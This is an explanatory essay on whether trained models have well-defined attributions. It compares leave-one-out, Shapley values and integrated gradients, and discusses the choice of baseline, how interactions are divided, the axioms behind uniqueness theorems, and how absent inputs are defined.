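# Do trained models have well-defined attributions, and are explanations of them rationalisations?

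## What an attribution is, and what it would take for a model to have one

An attribution is a list of numbers meant to measure how much each of several things contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. These things may be parts of the input, parts of the model's interior, or training examples. Researchers have built dozens of methods for computing attributions, but they disagree about whether the numbers describe something in the model or mostly reflect how someone chose to compute them.

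A trained model is a function f with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input x (the entries on a loan form, the pixels of a photograph, the words of a question) and returns an output f(x). During training, a program feeds the model examples, scores its errors with a formula called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. For most language models, the examples are stretches of text, and the loss is the average of −log p(next token | the tokens before it), where a token is a word or a fragment of one. This loss depends on the model only through the probabilities it assigns to the tokens that actually came next, so any change to the weights that raises those probabilities lowers the loss.

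Attributions usually concern a model's logits, the numbers it turns into probabilities in its last step. At each position in the text, the model computes a long vector h, its hidden state, and takes its dot product with a stored vector W_y for every token y in the vocabulary. The result, ℓ_y = h·W_y, is that token's logit. If there are only two candidate tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. A logit is a sum of products, so it is easier to divide into parts than a probability is.

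Someone who asks why a model gave an output may be asking about the world or about the model. If a bank's model refused a loan, they may want to know whether people who move house often really default more, or whether the entry for length of residence pulled the score down. Attribution concerns the model. It is also narrower than explanation in general, because it has to assign shares or scores. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats a scientific explanation as any answer to a "why" question, which could be a rule, a similar past case or a remark about what would have changed the outcome.

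### Inputs, internal parts, training examples

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines the three kinds of attribution in one form. For a given output f(x), an attribution function assigns a score to each input feature, each component of the model, or each training example.

The applicant who was refused a loan wants an input attribution. She wants to know which entries on the form counted against her, and US law gives her a right to the answer. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the kind of reason the law's drafters had in mind in 1976: a short residence in the area, a recent change of job, finances already over-extended. For a language model, the corresponding question is about tokens. *Scaling Inherently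 Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs, defines the score of token i as ℓ_y(x) − ℓ_y(x without i), the drop in the logit when a stand-in for absence replaces the token.

Attribution to internal parts measures how much each part of the network contributed to an output. Suppose a chatbot is asked about a sore knee and its reply contains the word "doctor". Some part of the network, perhaps a neuron or a direction in the hidden state associated with medical advice, may have raised that word's logit, and the attribution is the size of that increase. If the parts correspond to concepts that people recognise, the Guide Labs definition requires the logit ℓ_y to equal the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a remainder that belongs to no concept.

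The third case is a photo app that labels a neighbour's husky a wolf. Its developer wants to know which training photographs caused the error, in case some are mislabelled huskies worth deleting. "Attribution" here can mean influence, which is how the output changes if the model is retrained without a given photograph, or resemblance, which is how similarly the model represents a training photograph and the husky photograph. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues ask only for resemblance and say that it is not causation.

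These questions can have different answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model whose input attributions show no reliance on a sensitive feature, while its component attributions identify a set of neurons that encode a biased pattern.

### The easy case

The model f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ outputs 5 for the input (1, 1). Relative to the input (0, 0), where the output is 0, x₁ contributes 3 and x₂ contributes 2. These contributions add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness. Nobody disputes this division, because the effect of each variable is the same whatever the value of the other. *Shapley Values*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives the general rule for linear regression (weight times value) and adds that it works only because the model is linear.

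Even in this example, the analyst has chosen a baseline, the set of values that stand in for the inputs when they count as absent. Here it is (0, 0). If the baseline is (0, 1) instead, the output there is 2, the difference to be shared is 3, and all of it goes to x₁. The second input's share of the credit drops from two-fifths to zero, although the model is the same. Molnar's chapter uses another starting point, the average prediction, so an apartment's features explain why its predicted price differs from a mean of €310,000.

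Lenders face this choice in practice. Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must disclose the actual principal reasons for refusing credit. If a scoring system made the decision, the lender can identify those reasons in at least two ways. It can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

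The two can disagree. On an invented scorecard, an applicant gets 10 points for length of residence and 20 for income. People who just passed average 25 and 28, so she falls short of them by 15 on residence and 8 on income, and the main reason for her rejection is residence. All applicants average 27 and 40, so she falls short of them by 17 and 20, and the main reason is income. Either notice would report a factor that the system scored, with no arithmetic mistake. The scorecard alone doesn't determine which notice she should receive.

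### Three questions that look like one

The scorecard makes it possible to pull apart some questions that people often run together.

Here, an attribution counts as well-defined if it has exactly one value once the model, the output and the stated choices (such as the baseline) are fixed. The shares 3 and 2 meet this standard, and so do the shares 3 and 0 measured from (0, 1). The standard is low, but some methods fail it. Many of them sample at random, and Zhang and colleagues list variation between runs among the problems that all three kinds of attribution share. Unless the random seed counts as one of the stated choices, such a method does not give a single value.

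We can call an attribution determinate if the model, rather than the analyst, settles the choices. Nothing in the formula 3x₁ + 2x₂ favours (0, 0) over other baselines for representing absence. A model trained with a special symbol for "no information here" would itself provide a reason to use that symbol as the baseline.

An explanation is identifiable when the evidence and criteria in use admit only one candidate. Suppose an analyst cannot see the formula and has only records in which x₁ and x₂ were always equal. The outputs fit 3x₁ + 2x₂, 4x₁ + x₂ and 5x₁ equally well, but at (1, 1) these formulas give shares of 3 and 2, 4 and 1, and 5 and 0. For a linear model, testing the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) removes the ambiguity, so the shares measured from zero become identifiable. They are still not determinate, because the analyst chose to measure from zero.

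A complaint about attributions can therefore be right about the evidence for them and irrelevant to whether they are determinate, or the other way round. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues are making a point about evidence when they object that attributions computed for finished models are "not identifiable estimators". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make a claim about determinacy: "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." Their survey traces the methods back to five choices: how to define the output when only some features are present, what to compare with, which path to take from the baseline to the input, which nearby inputs to sample, and what quantity to conserve while passing credit back through a network. Once these are fixed, the attribution can usually be calculated.

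### Explaining a finished model, or building one to be explained

A post-hoc explanation is computed for a finished model that was not trained to support it. An inherently interpretable model is trained so that a specified attribution holds by construction. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes one camp that believes only models designed to be explained can be explained, and another that believes ordinary models can be too, however hard that may be.

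*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for designing models to be explained, and claims that "Explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. This seems right for explanations that are simpler models built to imitate the original, but it has less force against an attribution for a single output. "Setting x₂ to zero lowers this output by 2" is exactly true of the linear model but is far from a copy of it, and an equally short statement could be exactly true of a network with billions of weights.

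Rudin's more damaging point is that an imitation can predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Most models that predict re-arrest depend on age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data Rudin discusses. A simple imitation that uses race could therefore reproduce many of such a model's predictions and yield the explanation "because they are black", even though the original model never took race as an input.

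Such an explanation might convince a judge. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Earlier work had often merged the two. The paper's example is also a judge, who is given a prediction of re-arrest and for whom a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

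They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Helpfulness to users is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Expert approval isn't either, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model.

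Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models described as inherently interpretable, which is a claim that has to be checked. Their cautionary example is attention, a mechanism in which a network forms a weighted sum of internal representations. Many researchers read the weights as a measure of which words mattered. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues explain that in older networks of this kind, earlier layers had already mixed information between positions, so a large weight at a word's position did not necessarily mean a large weight on the word itself. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation of a complicated model will be perfectly faithful, and they would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than sort methods into faithful and unfaithful.

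### The sceptical argument

The case against post-hoc attribution has a simple core, for which the Guide Labs paper supplies most of the material.

1. Training rewards only prediction.
2. An attribution needs structure beyond prediction. There has to be a state that counts as an input's absence, for instance, or a division of the interior into parts that mean something.
3. Nothing else supplies that structure.
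4. So there is no attribution to recover.

The loss formula for language models supports the first premise, at least for that stage of training, and the need for a baseline in even the easiest example supports the second. Premise 3 is by far the weakest. A linear regression is also trained only to predict, yet its output divides cleanly between its inputs, because the person who chose a linear formula built that structure in. The architecture, the data and the procedure that adjusts the weights all shape the trained model, so it may have properties that don't appear in the loss. The sceptic can fairly reply that the regression came without a baseline. Whether premise 3 holds therefore depends on the model and on which piece of structure is in question.

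The conclusion also has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a post-hoc method may find the right attribution, but nothing in the training ensures that it does. If only this form is true, an attribution can be mistaken, and better tests might expose the mistake. In the strong form, there is no fact about the attribution for a method to get right or wrong, so two conflicting attributions for the same output are not really competitors, any more than the two refusal notices were.

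Madsen, Ismail and colleagues hold the weak form. They write that the structures post-hoc methods look for "were never created", which suggests the strong form, but they also state that each kind of post-hoc attribution "can in principle succeed" and that standard practice does not guarantee the conditions for success. The weak form is enough for their purpose, which is to argue for training models with attributions built in. Sarpong and Commey come closer to the strong form. They write that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct is "usually ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which set of axioms one prefers. Their position still allows an attribution with all its choices stated to be correct or incorrect relative to those choices.

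Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the opposing view as part of a larger argument that networks contain implicit explanations. On this view, a neural network is among the least likely places for facts to be missing, because researchers know its weights and architecture completely. They can change any internal value at any point, to any precision, and every such intervention has a definite, repeatable result.

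A sceptic of either kind can accept all of this. In the linear model, the values f(0, 0) = 0 and f(0, 1) = 2 are definite, but it is still open which of them we should subtract from 5 to find x₂'s contribution.

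## When an output divides uniquely among its inputs

With the baseline fixed at (0, 0), the standard methods all give the shares 3 and 2 for the model 3x₁ + 2x₂. They disagree on the product x₁·x₂, which is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline. One well-known method credits each input with 1, and two others credit each with 1/2. The disagreement comes from interaction, the part of an output that is not a sum of the inputs' separate effects.

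### Three ways to compute a share

Leave-one-out is the simplest method. It puts one input back to its baseline value, leaves the others alone, and records how far the output falls:

leave-one-outᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ reset to bᵢ)

Here x is the input, b is the baseline, and i is the index of one entry. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues define token scores of this kind.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing the joint earnings of a group of players. In a model, the inputs are the players. We start at the baseline and switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, in some order, noting how much the output changes at each switch. An input's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all possible orders. If v(S) is the output when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values, then for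 d inputs

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. An exact calculation needs 2ᵈ values of v, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs, so programs usually sample.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, moves all the inputs together along a straight line from the baseline. At each point it takes the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes with xᵢ alone, and it adds these up:

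IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt

The gradient at x alone would take less computation, but it can miss an effect entirely. The paper's example is a model with one input, x, whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x accounts for the whole output. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along the path from 0 to 2, so it includes the climb and attributes the full 1 to x.

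### Where the methods have to agree

All three methods give the same answer if the model is additive, meaning that it is a constant plus separate functions of the separate inputs:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d)

The functions gᵢ can be nonlinear. Resetting xᵢ to bᵢ changes only gᵢ, so leave-one-out gives gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(bᵢ). Switching xᵢ on changes the output by that same amount wherever it comes in the order, so the Shapley average is the same. Integrated gradients adds up the slope of gᵢ from bᵢ to xᵢ, which also gives gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(bᵢ). For x₁² + 5x₂ at (3, 1), measured from (0, 0), all three methods attribute 9 to x₁ and 5 to x₂.

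The agreement extends to methods not yet invented. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider any method whose shares add up to f(x) − f(b) and which gives zero to an input that never affects the output. When a model depends on only one input, such a method must give that input the whole difference. If the method is also linear, meaning that the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions, these conditions determine its attributions for every additive model.

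The 9 has support that doesn't depend on these conditions, because moving x₁ from 0 to 3 raises the output by 9 whatever the value of x₂. Someone could still reject the conditions and divide the 14 into 7 and 7.

Whether a model is additive depends on which output we want to explain. Suppose a classifier's logit is 3x₁ + 3x₂. Each input adds 3 to the logit when it goes from 0 to 1. When both inputs do so, the probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.998, but x₁ adds 0.45 to it if x₂ is still 0 and only 0.04 if x₂ is already 1. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compared Shapley values for the probability, the log-odds and the accept-or-reject decision of the same model. It found disagreements about which feature mattered most and even about the signs of contributions, and concluded that a model has no unique Shapley explanation. That is true, but it is less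 damaging than it sounds because an attribution concerns one stated output.

Different attribution methods give similar results on nearly linear models, with some exceptions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that the attribution from any method meeting their conditions equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. On inputs between 0 and 1, the remainder is at most L·d·M/2, where d is the number of inputs, M is the model's greatest curvature, and L limits how much the attribution can change when the model's outputs change slightly. Shapley values have a finite L. Integrated gradients doesn't, because it adds up slopes, and a ripple can have steep slopes while barely changing the outputs. The bound is also of little use for the many networks built from ReLUs, functions that return z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU has a sharp corner, and if we smooth it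 to make the curvature finite, M grows without limit as the smoothed network approaches the real one.

### Products and maxima

Each model in this table outputs 1 at the input shown and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so the total to divide among its inputs is always 1.

| Model and input | Leave-one-out | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
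| max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | undefined |
| x₁·x₂² at (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 |

Leave-one-out violates completeness because its scores can total more or less than the output. Removing either input from the product would reduce the output from 1 to 0, so the scores total 2. With the maximum, removing either input would leave the output at 1, so the scores total 0, even though removing both would reduce the output to 0. Each score correctly measures how much the output would fall without that input, but it isn't a share of the output.

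Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point out in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that integrated gradients is undefined for the maximum at (1, 1). The gradient does not exist where x₁ = x₂, which is true all along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Just off that line, the method gives all the credit to the larger input, which is x₁ at (1, 0.9) and x₂ at (0.9, 1). Shapley values are much less extreme, giving 0.55 to x₁ and 0.45 to x₂ at (1, 0.9).

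Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete, but they divide x₁·x₂² differently. Along the line used by integrated gradients, the gradients for x₁ and x₂ are t² and 2t², which integrate to 1/3 and 2/3. In general, integrated gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, while Shapley values divide it equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal split naive and give the example of x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, where integrated gradients assigns 100/101 of the output to x₁.

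Their preference looks less secure because integrated gradients depends on how someone chose to encode the inputs. Suppose a model prices square plots of land as rate × side², and integrated gradients gives two-thirds of the price to the side. If the input were area instead, the same pricing rule would be rate × area, and the plot's size would get one-half. Shapley values give one-half under both encodings because they use only the model's outputs at combinations of actual and baseline values. They therefore ignore how the model behaves between those values. The model x₁·x₂·(1 − x₂) outputs 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so both Shapley values at (1, 1) are 0, while integrated gradients gives 1/6 and −1/6.

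Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate the choice of path with a square and a curve that runs from its corner at (0, 0) to its corner at (1, 1) without turning back. If we add up the gradients of x₁·x₂ along the curve, x₁'s share is the area under it and x₂'s share is the area above it. The two shares always total 1. A straight line gives each input half, but bending the curve can give x₁ any share from 0 to 1. A route that raises x₁ first and x₂ second gives x₁ nothing, since changing x₁ has no effect while x₂ is 0. Shapley values average this route with the one that raises x₂ first.

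For the minimum at (1, 3), integrated gradients credits only x₁, the input that sets the output, while Shapley values credit both inputs equally. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed this problem in their original paper and wrote that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

Different functions can also have the same equal split. At (1, 1), Shapley values give 1/2 and 1/2 for the product, the maximum and the average (x₁ + x₂)/2. Someone who sees only the two halves can't tell whether removing x₁ would lower the output by 1, 0 or 1/2. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a much more general result about complete and linear methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024).

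### What Shapley's theorem proves

The usual defence of Shapley values is a theorem that they are the only shares to satisfy four conditions:

- Efficiency: game theorists' name for completeness.
- Symmetry: if two inputs make the same difference to every set of other inputs, they get equal shares.
- Null player: an input that makes no difference to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: the shares for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares for each.

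The proof splits any pattern of outputs, measured from the baseline, into a sum of pieces. With two inputs, one piece appears when x₁ is switched on, another when x₂ is switched on, and a joint piece only when both are. The null-player condition and efficiency give each single piece to its own input. The two inputs are interchangeable in the joint piece, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them half. By linearity, each input's total is the sum of its shares. With more inputs, there is a piece for every set of inputs, and the members of the set split it equally.

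The Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the inputs involved. For the maximum, the pieces are 1 for each input alone and −1 for their interaction, so each input gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

This is the only rule that satisfies the conditions. But the conditions don't establish that an interaction had shares before anyone applied the rule, and efficiency is an assumption that the shares should add up to the total. Without efficiency, other rules are possible. The Banzhaf value, which Sarpong and Commey also discuss, gives every set of other inputs equal weight. For x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), adding an input changes the output by 1 for one of the four sets of other inputs and by 0 for the rest, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4, while its Shapley value is 1/3.

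The theorem also requires someone to define v first. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) makes this step explicit by starting from a given model, input and "simplification function", which turns each pattern of present and absent features into something the model can process. It then proves that exactly one explanation satisfies local accuracy, missingness and restricted forms of symmetry and consistency. Consistency means roughly that if a feature's contributions to every set grow, its share can't shrink. A different simplification function can yield a different explanation, which is unique for that function. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, complain that the many definitions in use give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". Some of those definitions even give credit to features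 that the model never refers to. "Meaningless" is too strong when the baseline is settled, as it is here, but the theorem still depends on its axioms.

### The repaired theorem for integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is unique, but both claims in their argument were wrong as stated. The first was that only path methods, which add up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, satisfy completeness, linearity, the null-player condition and implementation invariance, which means that two networks with identical outputs for all inputs get identical attributions. The second was that the straight line is the only route that preserves symmetry, which means that two inputs get equal shares if they have equal values and equal baselines and swapping them never changes the model's output.

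Lerma and Lucas disproved the claim that only the straight line satisfies the symmetry condition. The condition applies only to inputs that share both a starting value and a final value. They built a route that is straight in those cases and generally curved in others, so it also satisfies the condition. They admit that the route is artificial and see no reason to use it.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) traced a flaw in the claim about path methods to a theorem that Sundararajan and colleagues had borrowed from economics. The theorem concerns sharing the cost of a joint project, where extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so its attributions have to allow negative numbers, and then nothing excludes routes that double back on themselves. Such a route can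 give an input a negative share even if raising that input never lowers the output, which no average of direct routes can do. Two later uniqueness claims, including one by Sundararajan and Najmi, failed for the same reason.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding a condition called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no share be negative if the output never falls on any direct route from baseline to input. At least for smooth models, the methods that satisfy this condition along with completeness, linearity and the null-player condition are exactly the path methods with direct routes and averages of them.

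Shapley values belong to this group, so singling out integrated gradients takes further conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give several alternative sets. One set considers only methods that use a single direct route, which excludes Shapley values. It also requires symmetry and shares that stay the same when an input's unit changes, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Another set includes proportionality, which requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, shares measured from zero are proportional to the inputs. For example, (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3) is 64. Integrated gradients divides this into 16 and 48, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley values are 19 and 45.

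Proportionality comes from paying investors according to what they put in, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks more sensible there than in machine learning. They also doubt that there is a single best attribution method. Sarpong and Commey think having several characterisations strengthens the case for integrated gradients, but they add that each one fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance. That qualification seems to matter more than the number of theorems, because a proof that assumes proportionality gives someone who doesn't accept it no reason to believe one set of shares over another.

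### Bricks and mortar

Biologists and philosophers had met this difficulty long before. In *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin imagined two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we cannot measure what fraction of the wall each built. Lewontin thought it equally senseless to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

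In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober compared such cases with Newtonian physics, where gravity and an electrical force may act on the same particle. We can work out the gravitational component without knowing any charges, and the electrical component without knowing any masses, and the two add up to the total force. If a corn plant's genes and fertiliser interact, its height has no such separate components for each.

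The argument is clearer for a small model than for a plant, because a biologist might still hope that another experiment on the plant would reveal the shares. We already know the output of x₁·x₂ for every possible input, so no further experiment could settle how to divide it between x₁ and x₂.

Later work on causal strength suggests that Lewontin was right about fractions but not about numbers in general. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning voters has degree 1. At (1, 1), both inputs have degree 1 in the product and 1/2 in the maximum.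 These degrees are definite even though the causes interact, but they total 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second, so they are not fractions of the result.

Jan Sprenger's *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* (2018) resembles the work on attribution more closely. He sets out axioms for measures of causal strength, argues that no single measure satisfies every natural constraint, and proves which conditions lead to which measure. One of his measures is the difference that a cause makes to the probability of its effect. In a deterministic model with outputs of 0 and 1, and the other inputs held fixed, this is the leave-one-out score. These scores need not add up to the total, but they show what would happen without the cause.

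### Leaving the interaction whole

If interactions have no natural shares, we could report them undivided. For two inputs, x₁'s own effect is f(x₁, b₂) − f(b₁, b₂), x₂'s own effect is f(b₁, x₂) − f(b₁, b₂), and the interaction is the rest of the difference to be explained. At (1, 1) this gives 0, 0 and 1 for the product, 1, 1 and −1 for the maximum, and 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for the average. The three models have the same Shapley values but different interactions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, show that, under modest assumptions, continuous inputs also have a unique full account of their interactions, and that attribution methods differ in how they distribute these interactions among the inputs.

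Giving every set of inputs its own term seems the best answer for two or three inputs, but it soon becomes unmanageable. Twenty inputs have 1,048,575 such sets, and a paragraph of text has far more than twenty tokens. A usable report has to limit the size of the sets, for example to pairs, and the larger interactions must then be divided among the remaining terms. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe, sets a limit of this kind and relies on further axioms to determine the values.

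Integrated Hessians, another method in their survey, extends integrated gradients to pairs of inputs by applying it twice. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), the first application gives each input half of the product, and the second divides each half again. This assigns 1/4 to x₁ with itself, 1/4 to x₂ with itself, and 1/4 to each ordering of the mixed pair. Half of a pure interaction therefore appears as effects of single inputs.

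The alternative is to keep dividing the output among the inputs and accept the axioms as a convention. Friends can split a restaurant bill equally without believing that they all ate the same amount. A lender that has to rank the reasons for a refusal also needs some rule, and using the same one for every applicant lets us compare applicants and makes it harder to choose a convenient answer case by case. On this view, "income contributed 12 points" means that a named rule, applied to this model from this baseline, returned 12. Anyone can check that result, but it doesn't show that the model contains a 12-point contribution from income.

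### Can a fairness axiom describe a mechanism?

Shapley's conditions suit people who have earned something together and must divide it. Inputs have no claims on an output, so it isn't obvious that the same conditions should apply to them.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau criticise the axioms as too rigid, because small and apparently reasonable changes to them produce contradictions. If we require the shares to add up to the output itself, with no baseline, then a model that always outputs 5 must divide 5 among inputs that each get zero under the null-player condition. If we require equal shares whenever two inputs are interchangeable in the model, even if their values differ, then the shares for x₁ + x₂ at (3, 1) must be 2 and 2, but linearity and the null-player condition already require 3 and 1.

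They therefore keep only linearity and start from very simple models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. An analyst chooses the attribution for each box, and adding up the boxes gives the attribution for a general model. One choice is to give x₁ the average output when x₁ keeps its value and x₂ ranges evenly from 0 to 1. For x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), each input then gets 1.5, although the output is only 2. For a model that ignores x₁ and outputs x₂, x₁ still gets 1/2. The new framework is more flexible, but it leaves the analyst with more to choose and loses the agreement on additive models, the one case where the numbers had independent support.

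The axioms differ in how strongly they can claim to describe the model. The null-player condition has factual content, because if changing an input never changes the output, giving that input a positive share would misdescribe the model. Linearity is plausible when a system really does average several models. But Shapley's proof also uses it to split the maximum into x₁ + x₂ minus a joint piece, and a network that compares two numbers and passes on the larger may never compute those parts. Symmetry only prevents us from favouring an input without a reason. Efficiency has the weakest claim to be descriptive. For the product, it is a fact that removing either x₁ or x₂ lowers the output by 1, but the requirement that the shares total 1 is a bookkeeping rule. Sarpong and Commey treat the choice of axioms as a modelling decision, which seems right, at least for efficiency.

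Implementation invariance is also a problem if attributions are meant to describe mechanisms. Sundararajan and colleagues had a good reason for it, since training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and they thought attributions shouldn't depend on which weights it happened to produce. But the way a program computes a function is its mechanism. Consider a program whose inputs are always 0 or 1. It reads x₁, and if x₁ is 1 it outputs 1 and stops. Otherwise it outputs x₂. This program computes the maximum, so at (1, 1) the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, and x₂ gets half the credit even though the program never read it.

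## What it means for an input to be absent

The disputes over interaction were about how to attribute an output given a baseline, but choosing the baseline is also a problem. Shapley's shares are unique only once someone has defined v(S), the output when only the inputs in S are present. An ordinary model doesn't define this output, because it needs a value for every input. The function 3x₁ + 2x₂, for example, can't be evaluated with only one number. If a loan application has no income on it, a loan model either stops with an error or uses a value that a programmer chose to fill the gap.

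The baseline value that stands in for an absent input directly affects the attributions, even when the inputs don't interact. For the model 3x₁ + 2x₂ at the input (1, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the attributions to x₁ and x₂ from 3 and 2 to 0 and 2.

### Three ways to leave an input out

The definition used so far gives every absent input a fixed baseline value:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest)

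Another takes the absent inputs from real data, pays no attention to the inputs that are present, and averages the outputs:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

If income is absent from a 19-year-old's application, the program tries the incomes of many past applicants, retired surgeons included. Researchers call the resulting shares interventional Shapley values, because the program overwrites inputs by force. Conditional (or observational) Shapley values instead draw only on cases that match the inputs present, so the 19-year-old's missing income would come from other 19-year-olds:

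v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

These definitions come apart when inputs are correlated. Take the model f = x₁, and suppose that x₂ equals x₁ in all the data and that both average zero. At (1, 1), the values of v are:

| Inputs present | Draws regardless of the others | Draws conditional on the others |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x₂ is present alone. Interventional draws ignore x₂, so x₁ averages 0, but conditional draws always set x₁ to 1, because x₂ = 1 occurs only with x₁ = 1. The interventional shares are therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In the conditional column, whichever input comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each input's share is 1/2.

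Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use almost the same example to argue against the conditional definition, which gives half the credit to an input that the model ignores. The null-player condition seemed to rule this out. They explain that Shapley's conditions apply to v, and x₂ affects the conditional v even though it doesn't affect f.

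The conditional and interventional definitions agree when the inputs are independent. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues give the example of x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where each input has an average of zero. If the inputs are independent, the shares are 1, 2 and 3 under both definitions. If x₂ and x₃ are instead jointly normal with correlation ρ, their interventional shares stay at 2 and 3, but their conditional shares become 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, which both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

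Each definition also leaves choices open. When several inputs are missing, an interventional method can draw them together from one real record or separately from different records. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this choice changes even the total attribution. If x₁ and x₂ are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half, the product x₁·x₂ averages 1/2 over real records, but 1/4 when the method draws each input separately. At (1, 1), the product is 1, so the amount to divide between the inputs is 1/2 with joint draws and 3/4 with separate draws.

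Conditional draws need enough matching cases. Suppose no other applicant has exactly the same income, age or debts as the applicant in question. Then the first entry we switch on narrows the data to her record and gets all the credit. Every entry gets the same share when we average over the orders, however the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting near matches too, but the shares changed with the tolerance, and they found no clear way to set it. In their test, a linear model of diabetes used three of ten inputs, but the conditional method also gave credit to the other seven.

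### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that it is correct to draw values for absent inputs regardless of the other inputs. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number in the income box. The number causes the program's output, and we can change it without changing the real income. Changing one box also leaves the other boxes alone, so the right average for them is the unconditional one. They were criticising SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values. Its creators had defined absence conditionally and computed the unconditional average as an approximation. On this view, the approximation was right from the start, and attempts to bring it closer to the conditional definition made it worse.

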